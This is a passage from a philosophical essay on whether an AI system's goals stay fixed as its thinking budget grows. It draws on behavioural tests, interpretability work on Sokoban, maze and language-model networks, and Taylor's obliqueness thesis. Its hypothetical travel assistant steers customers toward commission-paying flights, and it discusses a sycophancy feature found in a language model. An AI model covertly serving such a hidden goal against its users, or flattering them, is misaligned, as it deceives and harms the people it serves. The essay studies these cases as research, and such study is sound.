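| Training environment, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. Its goal is the same in both cases.

The models can disagree because only 40% of patients in the training environment already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Of that 40%, half (20% of all patients) do well on treatment 0 and all do well on treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were different. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of that 60% would do well on it and all would do well on treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 would then be 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage would be 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.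 Each treatment could be worse than the other, so the observer can't rule out either.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt give an exact condition for ruling out a decision *d\** after an intervention sets some variable to the value *z*. When outcomes are simply good or bad and the AI has no other information about the case, there must be an alternative *d* for which

P_d(*z*, good) + P_d\*(*z*, bad) > 1.

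The first term is how often, in training, the variable already had the value *z* and the outcome was good when the AI chose *d*. The second is how often the variable had that value and the outcome was bad when the AI chose *d\**. In the medical example each term is at most 0.4, so the observer could not have ruled out either treatment even if the outcomes had been as one-sided as possible.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of what it might do. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.

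All of this assumes that the observer knows exactly what the AI wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt also consider an AI that has adopted its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the official measure is good. The worst cases then become −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. If nothing connects the two measures, both worst cases become −1, the lowest possible value.

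The same reasoning applies to a change in thinking budget. Suppose that, for a patient on the second drug, the medical AI recommends treatment 1 after brief reasoning and treatment 0 after long reasoning. Its goal could have stayed the same while its world model changed from the first to the second. A different choice in an unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence of a different goal. A developer who was certain that the AI's goal would stay the same still could not predict which treatment it would recommend with a larger budget.

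### Giving both budgets the same information

If different expectations can explain different choices, we should remove the difference in expectations before comparing goals. On this view, a system has the same goals on two thinking budgets if it makes the same choices on both when given the same information about their consequences.

The travel assistant's two possible goals favour different flights when the cheapest flight pays no commission, so we can test it on requests of that kind. Suppose it recommends the flight that pays commission for 10% of these requests after brief reasoning and 90% after long reasoning. We then repeat the requests at both reasoning lengths, adding a table of every flight's fare and commission. If the rate after brief reasoning rises to 88% and the rate after long reasoning stays at 90%, the assistant apparently had the goal of earning commission all along but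 lacked the facts when it reasoned briefly. If the rate after brief reasoning rises only to 12%, ignorance about commission does not explain the difference.

Further changes could show what the assistant is trying to achieve. In a version of contingency degradation, we could tell it that the company will receive the same commission whichever flight it recommends. If its goal is to earn commission, it would no longer have a reason to prefer the expensive flight. We could also tell it that the company must give away all the commission it earns. An assistant that still recommended the expensive flight would either have commission as a goal in itself or be following a habit.

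The test gives a clear answer for the chess program that plays to lose beyond depth 10. If we tell the program that a certain move leads to a forced win, it plays the move at depth 4 and avoids it at depth 12. On this view, wanting to win consists in steering towards wins, so the program cannot still want to win at depth 12 and just be picking the worst moves.

We have to give the chess program information about outcomes, not the action values from its deeper search, because those values already depend on its goal at depth 12. If we copied them to depth 4, the shallow search would agree with the deep one even if the two had opposite goals.

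Telling a system what will happen can also hide a change of goal. In the earlier example with two states, act *a* yields 3 in state 1 and act *b* yields 2 in state 2. An agent that knows which state holds will choose *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2, even if it has come to care half as much about payoffs in state 1. The change shows only when the agent is uncertain, so we should also tell it, on both budgets, that each state has a probability of 1/2. If it then chooses *a* on the small budget and *b* on the large one, and it believed us both times, its goals have changed. If it may not have believed us, we again can't tell whether its beliefs or its goals changed.

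### When the supplied text persuades

The easiest way to give the assistant facts in its short run is to show it the reasoning it wrote in its long run. But that reasoning may include a sentence such as "the company depends on commission, so this flight is the better choice". If the assistant then recommends the commission flight, it may have learned a fact relevant to a goal it already had, or reading the sentence may have given it a new goal. In the second case, we would wrongly conclude that its goal had been the same all along.

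Removing the arguments and keeping only the facts helps, but even a bare table can influence the assistant, because a column headed "commission" suggests that commission is important. We could add equally prominent columns for legroom, emissions and the airline's donations to charity. We could also show the assistant a table in which only the donations stand out. If it then recommends the flight whose airline donates most, it probably follows whatever the table emphasises, and its response to the commission column is weak evidence of its earlier goals.

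To decide which sentences inform and which persuade, we have to separate beliefs from values in the text. This is easier than separating them in a network, since most people agree that a fare is a fact and that "better" expresses a judgement. Some sentences are harder to classify. "The company will close without this income" is a factual claim, but someone might include it only to change what the assistant cares about.

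Another method avoids supplying the facts. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes an approach by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do, then how far it uses that ability for a given task. We could ask the travel assistant directly for the flight with the highest commission and let it reason only briefly. If it nearly always finds the right one, but recommends the cheapest flight when nobody mentions commission, lack of ability doesn't explain its usual choice. This result would make a difference in goals more likely, though the assistant may still want commission and not think to look for it. The test also wouldn't require the assistant to read any argument for commission.

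The assistant can also fail the test even if its goals are the same. Like the thirsty rats that had never tasted sucrose while thirsty, it may have the relevant information and not use it. A short run might not leave enough time to compare 200 rows of a table. Before concluding from a failed test that the assistant's goals differ, we should check that it can answer simple questions about the table in a run of the same length.

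### Who decides which changes count

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal more finely. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, we can ask whether any cheese would do, whether it would run as fast for cheese it could eat only tomorrow, and whether it wants the whole cheese or just the protein. Each question gives us another change to test, and no fact about the mouse determines when we should stop.

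The choice of what to measure can decide the result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. This goal is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which rewards whatever the system does. A system may also look aimless because nobody thought to measure what its goals are about.

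These objections show that we have to specify a goal before we can test for it, but they don't show that the result is up to us. Whether salt dissolves depends on the liquid and the temperature, and we choose which to ask about, but it is an objective fact that salt dissolves in water at 20 °C. Similarly, it is an objective fact whether the travel assistant would still recommend a flight if the commission went to a rival company.

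The difficulty for the invariance claim is that the verdict can depend on which changes are tested. Suppose the assistant has the table of fares and commissions, and responds to changes in either in the same way on both reasoning budgets. But when the commission goes to a rival company, the assistant stops favouring the commission flight after long reasoning and not after brief reasoning. Someone who varies only fares and commission amounts will conclude that the assistant's goals are the same on both budgets, while someone who also varies the recipient will conclude that they differ. A developer can at least test changes that customers are likely to bring about, though the conclusion may not hold outside that range of circumstances.

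We also have to decide what counts as the system. A thermostat that turns on a heater in a cold room won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, because a network with fixed weights will usually adapt to a new environment only if someone retrains it.

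This matters because the invariance claim is about a system whose weights stay fixed. If the goal belongs to the network together with its training process, more thinking can't change it, but the network may not steer towards it in any particular run. A language model is a less clear case than a thermostat. Its weights are fixed too, but it can often adapt to a change described in its prompt, so it may count as an agent for changes of that kind.

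### Whether the thinking budget is one of the changes

If a goal is what a system keeps steering towards when circumstances vary, we have to decide whether its thinking budget is one of those circumstances. If it is, anything the system pursues on only some budgets is not one of its goals. The invariance claim is then true by definition, and we have to ask instead whether the system has any goals at all. An assistant that, given the same facts, favours low fares after brief reasoning and commission after long reasoning would have neither as a goal. It might have a vaguer goal, such as recommending a real flight to the right city.

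The alternative is to fix the thinking time, vary everything else to find the system's goal, and then compare the goals found at different thinking times. The invariance claim can then turn out false, so this is the version that suits the question. But it treats thinking time differently from other circumstances. We would normally say that a person who wants different things when hurried has inconsistent desires, not a separate set of goals for each amount of time.

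Even then, a system may have no goal on the small budget to compare with its goal on the large one. Leela's policy network chooses moves without search. If we changed the rule used in the engine's search so that giving checkmate counted as a loss, the network alone would still suggest the same moves, but with enough search the engine would begin to avoid giving checkmate. By the standards of the animal experiments, the network alone has a habit of playing moves that usually win, and the engine with search has something closer to a goal. The extra computation would then have neither kept nor changed the network's goal, because on this view the network didn't have one.

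## The view that goals are fixed by internal mechanisms

A second realist view holds that a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and directs the system's actions towards it. In a simple chess program, the rule for scoring finished games does this. In the full Leela engine, the goal would be whatever mechanism makes the engine respond to a change in what counts as winning, a change its policy network alone would not respond to. On this view, a network has a goal if it contains such a state, and more thinking leaves the goal unchanged if that state stays the same and keeps directing the network's actions.

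Studying internal mechanisms could help when the results of external tests depend on which changes people try. If researchers could find the state that drives the travel assistant's recommendations, they could examine it directly.

### Shopping lists and inventories

A list of groceries can be a shopping list, which sets out what to buy, or an inventory, which records what was bought. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper should change the contents of the bag for a shopping list, but correct the list for an inventory. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, takes the example from Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive. Both lists may contain exactly the same words, so we have to know how someone uses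 a list to tell which kind it is.

Millikan explains use in terms of function, which is roughly the effect that accounts for why things of a certain type keep being reproduced. A state is directive if its function is to guide the system to bring about what the state represents. It is descriptive if the system can rely on it successfully only when it is true. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps me stay dry only if the umbrella is there. For a network, training could take the place of natural selection, so we would ask which effects of a state explain why training preserved it.

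A state can cause an outcome without representing it. Ward (2026) gives the example of a nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract, in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Ward calls this a trigger, because the cell always has the same effect and we can explain that effect without mentioning a command. A directive state represents an outcome only if it could bring that outcome about through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. Ward also requires small changes in the state to make small changes in the outcome. The brain states that keep us balanced while we throw a ball don't represent throwing it, because they contribute to almost everything we do.

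These conditions rule out some of the strange goals Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. Their greedy pair gives a system a reward for each action it takes, but a state that prompts only one action is a trigger rather than a goal. A directive state also represents the outcome it helps to bring about, so a state that reliably steers a chess engine towards wins can't represent losing as its goal.

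### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person determine what that person believes and wants. Chalmers (2025) proposes a computational version of this question in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The aim of what he calls propositional interpretability is to work out a network's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be, from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. He allows "goals" and "models" to replace desires and beliefs, so that the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

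The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a second system would record a network's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess system contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. We could check the invariance claim by comparing complete logs from a short and a long run. We would expect the judgements and subgoals to differ, but the claim would be true if the final goals were the same.

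Most current methods find concepts, which are not enough for such a log. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and humans could be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition still would not show its direction of fit. A system might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it aims to cause one.

Chalmers distinguishes two sources of evidence about what a state represents: information, meaning what the state correlates with, and use, meaning what the state goes on to do. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple model trained to read some fact from a network's activations. In one study he describes, probes could read the positions of the pieces from a network that played the board game Othello. When the researchers changed the activations so that a probe read a white piece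 instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. This makes it more plausible that the network had something like a belief about that square.

Doing the same for goals is harder. Researchers train a probe on examples where they already know the answer, such as boards on which they know where the black and white pieces are, so to train one for goals they would need networks whose goals they already know.

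### One variable at every budget

Internal mechanisms could show which account of a network's goals is correct when no choice the network could make would distinguish between them. In the two-state example, suppose one network stores a probability of 1/2 for each state and payoffs of 3 for act *a* in state 1 and 2 for act *b* in state 2. Another stores probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and payoffs of 1.5 and 2. A third stores only a value for each act, 1.5 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and all three networks choose *a*.

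If the stored probabilities also guide the networks' predictions, the face-value account is true of the first network and the discounted account is true of the second. Neither is true of the third, which has no separate probabilities or payoffs. Suppose further reasoning corrects the second network's probabilities to 1/2 each. It switches to *b* while its payoffs stay the same, so it has kept its goal. If the third network switches to *b*, there are no stored payoffs to compare before and after.

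This suggests that the invariance claim is true of a network if one internal variable guides its choices at every thinking budget, and if editing that variable shifts its choices towards the same outcome at each budget, even if the actions differ. If we edit a simple chess program so that draws count as wins, it will seek draws at depth 4 and at depth 12, though it may play different moves to get them. If we make the same edit to the program that reverses its scores above depth 10, it will seek draws at depth 4 and avoid them at depth 12, so the criterion correctly implies that this program's goal changes with depth.

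The variable must also be a goal and not a belief. Changing the fares that the travel assistant has on record would affect its recommendations after both brief and long reasoning, but by giving it false beliefs. If we edit a goal instead, the assistant should recommend different flights and still quote the right fares. A weak effect after brief reasoning does not rule out a goal, since the assistant may not have had time to find a flight that suits its new goal.

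Goals can also be inactive. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from dormant ones, which it would encode in its weights. If we counted every goal that appears during long reasoning as previously dormant, the invariance claim would be true of every network, because the weights don't change during reasoning. We could avoid this by counting a goal as dormant only if something other than more reasoning can activate it. For example, the assistant plausibly already had the goal of earning commission if a table of commissions is enough to activate it in a short run, but the goal is probably new if only 50,000 tokens of reasoning can produce it.

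### Networks that store everything together

The criterion assumes that a network has separate internal states that we can identify with particular goals. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that some networks have no such states. Common sense treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, meaning a person can gain or lose them one at a time, and each may or may not have an effect on a given occasion. In one of the paper's examples, Alice wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She may go there only because she wants to talk to the assistant, even though the e-mails would have been reason enough. We normally assume there is a fact about which desire made her go.

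Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, with sixteen inputs, four hidden units and one output, to classify sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. Its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified "cats have legs" correctly, although that sentence was not in its training data. Each answer used many of the same weights, and each weight helped to store many sentences. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one sentence played a part in a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. Many of its weights differed from those of the first, and no part of it corresponded to the added sentence.

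They conclude only that if human memory works like these networks, then people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them. They say the argument extends to desires, so it would also apply to a network's goals. Suppose the travel assistant recommends the cheapest flight, which is also the one that pays commission. If the same weights handle fares and commissions in this mixed way, there may be no fact about whether the fare or the commission led to the recommendation.

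Many weights can work together, though, and still produce a state that varies independently of others. Researchers can test whether this happens in a given network. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if the edit had changed a single belief. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state was discrete enough to have some of the effects we would expect of a belief, but it was less general than an ordinary belief.

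### States that describe and direct at once

Even a discrete state may not be clearly a belief or a goal. When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks. Millikan argues that this call is directive, because its function is to make the chicks come and eat, and also descriptive, because it works only if there is food. Millikan named such states pushmi-pullyu representations. The call presumably makes the chicks run over directly, without their first inferring that they should from a belief that there is food and a desire to eat.

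Millikan thinks that a pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than either a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two, because an animal with separate beliefs and desires also needs some way of combining them. She expects these representations to survive wherever they work as well as separate beliefs and desires. Human intentions may be one example. My intention to travel tomorrow guides what I do and also gives me a forecast to plan around.

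Learned action values seem to be another example. In the chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained, the number for each move is a forecast of the result and is also used to choose which move to play. If an action's value rises from 5 to 8 after more thinking, we can't say whether the belief or the goal changed, because the value doesn't have separate parts for each. Comparing the chess forecasts with actual results could show whether they had improved, but it wouldn't reveal a separate record of what winning is worth.

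Theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents by its function. Artiga objects, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, that they make every representation pushmi-pullyu, meaning that it both describes the world and directs action. If so, we can't use these theories to identify which states are goals, and a realist who relies on direction of fit would need a different account of it. The problem with action values would remain whichever theory of representation is correct, because a program that plays the move with the highest number doesn't need separate beliefs and desires.

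### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Some of the most detailed evidence about what happens inside a network as it computes for longer comes from studies of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs its internal state through the same three layers three times before each move. It learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no model of the game. To make it compute for longer, researchers show it the same board several times and ignore the moves it chooses. They call each repetition a thinking step.

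*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. In training, the network received 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.1 for every step. Someone who saw only its moves might therefore say that it wanted to place a box quickly when it had little time to think, and to finish the level when it had more.

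To see what the extra steps change inside the network, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on its internal activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the network would push a box off that square later in the level, and in which direction. They did much better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced a promising route when it turned out to be blocked. During training, the network began to form these plans at the same time as it began to benefit from extra computation.

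Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes and could predict where boxes would move 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The plans became longer and more accurate over the thinking steps. To test whether the network used these plans, they edited its activations. A probe multiplies each activation in a list *h* by a weight in a list *p* and adds up the results, which gives a score *p*·*h* for a direction such as "up". The edit raises this score to a chosen level α while changing the activations as little as possible:

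*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *p*·*h*) / ‖*p*‖²,

where ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The team also set the scores for the other directions to zero. This table gives the results on difficult levels. The F1 score measures how well a probe reads the network, and 100 is perfect. In the best case, the team tried several alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
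|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The results show that a network can contain information it makes little use of. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the information it detected had little effect. Editing the directions of the boxes had by far the largest effect, so these directions are the best candidates for a plan that the network acts on.

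A plan is a means to a goal, however, and more thinking is supposed to change it. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of how good each plan was, and didn't find one. They tentatively concluded that the network improves a plan by rules of thumb rather than comparing several complete plans and choosing the best. They may have missed a different kind of evaluation.

The network shows some signs of continuing to steer towards a solution. Edits to the boxes' directions seemed to fail when they would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the team stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, the network usually formed and followed a better one. This resembles Ward's condition that a directive state should be able to reach its outcome by different routes. But each edit changed only one square and left the rest of the original plan in place, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest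 that this may explain both results.

The network also gets more time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first few steps of a level. Its plans had an F1 score of 51% at the start of these circles and 68% at comparable moments. Giving it six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. An interpreter who saw only the moves might have counted the circles as mistakes, or even supposed that the network liked making them.

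*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Some channels in the network's internal state each store future pushes in one direction. The weights connecting these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a model of the game. When a plan fails, negative activation travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which lets another plan develop.

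The weights that encode how boxes move are a good candidate for something like a belief. If the network has a separate goal, part of it may lie in the mechanism that makes plans start from targets rather than other squares. To apply the criterion, we would have to make plans start from, say, the corners without changing where the network registers the targets. We would then compare its behaviour with no thinking steps to its behaviour with six. If it tried to push boxes into corners both times, we would have found one variable that guides its choices in both cases.

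### Cheese in a maze

An experiment with a maze-solving network shows how easily a belief can look like a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that guides a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. The researchers found 11 channels whose activity follows the position of the cheese, and they could send the mouse to other parts of the maze by changing that activity.

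On 13 by 13 mazes, they measured how likely the mouse was to take the path to the square they had chosen. The score, averaged over all reachable squares, was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting the cheese on the chosen square worked better, so the network probably had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

We could describe these channels as representing where the mouse is trying to go, or as representing where the cheese is, in which case the edit gave the network a false belief. The mouse would go to the chosen square under either description. The channels may also do both, like the hen's call, which signals where the food is and makes the chicks go there.

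The evidence for a separate goal would be better if an edit made the mouse avoid cheese, or look for something else, while the channels still tracked the cheese correctly. Even then, the goal might consist of several mechanisms. If some matter more when a network has little time to think and others when it has plenty, editing one would have different effects depending on how much time the network has. The network's goal might then be partly the same in both cases.

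### Value-like features in language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of neurons in language models contains most of the information about reward. The researchers call the ones that encode value "value neurons" and the ones that encode the difference between expected and received reward "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that do something similar. Interventions on the value neurons confirmed a specific connection with reward. These neurons occupy similar positions across datasets and models.

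A model's value neurons represent a forecast rather than a goal, because "value" in reinforcement learning means the reward that a system can expect. The researchers also use these neurons as a simple measure of the model's confidence. If a model works on a mathematics problem for longer and finds a solution, we should expect its value neurons to change even if its goal stays the same. A model that was trying to give wrong answers could have neurons that predict correct answers just as well.

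To show that a set of neurons encodes a goal, researchers would have to change those neurons and find that the model pursued a different outcome while its confidence about what would happen stayed the same. A model that only gave up sooner or checked its work more often after the edit might have the same goal but a different estimate of its chances of success. Researchers would also need to repeat the edit with several limits on how much the model can reason.

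Chalmers also discusses a feature for sycophancy that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active when the model flatters the user, but its role is unclear. The model may have the goal of being sycophantic, but it could also flatter people without representing flattery at all, just as a person can be a flatterer without having the concept. In that case, the feature would correspond to a trait, and it would be a mistake to record "be sycophantic" as a goal in a thought log.

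### Whether labels bring interpretation back

An interpretivist could object that researchers who name neurons are still interpreting. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet used a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations using only a few units at a time from a very large set (about 100 of 34 million in the largest version). Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning, but Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responds especially to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges can activate it too, so "Golden Gate Bridge" is not the only reasonable label.

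Realists can reply that a label is a hypothesis that an experiment can show to be wrong. The Sokoban probe for the next target read something from the network, but editing what it read rarely changed the network's behavior. The researcher chooses the label and the experiment, but the effect of the edit is a fact about the network, whatever the label.

Uncertainty about how to label a goal may also matter less for the invariance claim than for other questions. Suppose one internal variable guides the travel assistant's recommendations at every reasoning length. It responds to low fares and also to a particular airline, because that airline is usually the cheapest. One researcher calls it a goal of saving money, and another calls it a goal of booking that airline. If the variable has the same causes and effects in short and long runs, they can still agree that the assistant's goal stayed the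 same.

Deciding what counts as the same variable requires more interpretation. In a chess program, we can point to the same line of code at every search depth. In a neural network, a neuron can stay in the same place but have different effects as the reasoning gets longer, and the same role can pass from one group of neurons to another. If we identify the variable by its position, we may conclude that the goal persisted even though the variable's role changed. Identifying it by its role means deciding how similar two roles must be, which raises the question of which descriptions are best.

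How a network uses a state may not be enough to settle the state's direction of fit either. Chalmers describes one principle of use, close to dispositionalism, that defines what a system desires partly by what it believes. To apply this principle to an internal state, we need to know which other states are beliefs. So the problem of inferring beliefs and values together recurs inside the network, although researchers there have far more evidence and can intervene on each state separately.

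### When no such variable exists

A search for one variable that guides choice at every thinking budget could fail for several reasons. The researchers may have missed the variable, as the maze researchers missed some of the mechanisms behind cheese-seeking. In that case, the evidence does not settle whether the invariance claim is true.

The network may also have different goal states in runs of different lengths. For example, one state might steer the travel assistant towards low fares in short runs, while another steers it towards commission in long runs. The invariance claim would then be false. It would also be false if the same state steered the assistant towards opposite outcomes in short and long runs.

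A network may also have no state that directs it towards an outcome on any budget. It might contain only triggers, or action values that nobody can divide into a forecast and a goal. On this view, such a network has no goals, so it can't keep the same ones. We could call the invariance claim false because it implies that there are goals, or empty because it isn't about anything. Either way, the claim doesn't help a developer predict what the network will do on a larger budget.

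One could also conclude that our idea of a goal needs revising. Ramsey and colleagues note that when scientists replace a theory, they sometimes keep the things it described and sometimes reject them. Copernicus changed astronomers' account of how the planets move, but they still believed in planets. Physicists who gave up the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric concluded that the fluid didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues say there is no precise rule for telling such cases apart, so we have to judge how different the new things are from the old ones.

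Chalmers would allow new categories for AI systems where belief and desire don't fit well, and action values might be one of them. But if we counted a network's action values as its goals, the invariance claim would be false for nearly every network that benefits from more thinking, because thinking improves the network's choices by changing its action values.

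## The view that thinking changes values as well as beliefs

Even if a network has a clear and separate goal, thinking might change it. Taylor defends a general form of this idea, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones, and that agents don't usually have a separate set of values that thinking doesn't change. She contrasts this with two simpler views: the strong orthogonality thesis, on which an agent's intelligence has almost no bearing on what it wants, and the view that all agents approach the same final goals as they become more intelligent.

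Her thesis covers any increase in intelligence, including increases from training or new observations. A larger thinking budget gives an agent neither, so her arguments count against the invariance claim only where thinking alone could produce the change they describe.

Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, where 0 would mean that values converge completely and 90 that they are independent of intelligence. She calls the figure rough and intuitive, and admits that it is unclear what question it answers. A reader who replied to her guessed 60, and neither figure is based on a measurement.

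### Preferences that contain loops or arbitrary differences

Taylor first argues that no real system in a complex environment can compute the expected utility of everything it might do, so it relies on shortcuts. With little compute, it may have preferences that don't fit any utility function.

Suppose the travel assistant compares flights two at a time. It prefers the morning flight to the noon flight because it is cheaper, the noon flight to the evening flight because it is shorter, and the evening flight to the morning flight because it has more legroom. If it would pay $1 each time to swap to a flight it prefers, it could start with the morning flight, pay $3 and end up with the morning flight again. With more thought, the assistant might notice the loop and reverse one of the three preferences. The resulting ranking depends on which one it reverses, and the assistant had no earlier utility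 function to determine which ranking is right.

This is a good argument about systems whose preferences start out inconsistent. It doesn't apply to a simple chess program, which plays badly at depth 1 but has a consistent rule for scoring finished games. The change may also be small. An assistant that removes one loop in its ranking of thousands of flights keeps nearly all of its preferences.

Taylor makes a similar argument from symmetry. When people think about what they value, they often notice that they treat two things differently without a good reason, and they change their values to remove the difference. Her examples include the belief that you would not survive if identical atoms replaced the ones in your body, and the question of whether enough tiny harms to different people could outweigh the torture of one person. She says that people who have thought more about such questions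 are more likely to accept the counterintuitive answers. This is weak evidence that thinking changes values, because people who like counterintuitive answers may be more likely to spend time on the questions.

Suppose the assistant treats an hour's delay as costing a customer $20 on an outbound trip and $40 on the trip home. After long reasoning, it finds no relevant difference between the two and decides to use one figure for both. Consistency doesn't determine whether that figure should be $20, $40 or something in between.

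Taylor thinks it is hard to describe such a change as learning more about a fixed set of values. In the assistant's case, one could plausibly reply that it always wanted to save customers trouble and had misjudged how much trouble delays cause, since there are facts about that. The reply is less convincing for someone who changes their mind about torture, because it is not obvious what fact they had wrong.

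### Logical induction

Taylor's most technical argument uses logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner should handle mathematical claims that it hasn't yet proved. Standard probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about such claims. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from basic arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), which Taylor co-wrote, offers logical induction as an alternative.

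A logical inductor treats its beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor sets a price for each share every day, and a price of 50 cents means it gives the sentence a 50% probability. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. Traders, which are efficient computer programs, buy and sell shares at the inductor's prices. The inductor must set its prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

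This requirement has many consequences. Suppose the inductor always charged 50 cents for a share in the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader could profit by repeatedly selling such shares, because only about one in ten of these claims is true. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents for digits that nobody can compute quickly. The price of each sentence must also eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying whenever it was low and selling whenever it was high.

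Some sentences are undecidable, so the theorem prover will never prove or disprove them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of such a sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1. Taylor points out that different inductors can settle on different prices, so thinking doesn't lead them all to the same beliefs. These prices also change before they settle, as the inductor makes them consistent with one another, and it is hard to know in advance which sentences are undecidable. The inductor therefore has no obvious part that stays fixed, as a stored goal would.

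To extend this account from beliefs to values, Taylor imagines adding a utility symbol to the inductor's language, so that it also prices sentences about how much each outcome is worth. Whether thinking then changes the inductor's values depends on how its axioms constrain the symbol. If they define an outcome's utility as the number of paperclips in it, a change in price is just a better estimate of that number, and the goal stays the same. If the axioms don't mention utility, the inductor will still revise its prices for these sentences, even though no fact makes them right or wrong. Only the second case supports Taylor's view, and we don't know whether trained networks resemble it.

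The argument also concerns the very long run. The longer paper on the theory, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows that an inductor still meets the requirement if we change its prices on any finite number of days. The requirement therefore allows any prices for the first million days. A real system can only do a finite amount of thinking, so the theory shows how thinking could change values but doesn't predict that it will after any particular amount.

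Two inductors with the same axioms could settle on different values. A defender of the invariance claim could still say that each inductor's real values are the ones it would eventually settle on, so that thinking only brings it closer to them. But it is hard to see what makes those values the inductor's own from the start, unless we define them that way.

### A goal whose concept splits in two

Taylor's argument from ontology is the most direct challenge to the idea of an unchanged goal. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. A utility function ranks outcomes described in some ontology, and a system that thinks harder may replace that ontology with a better one.

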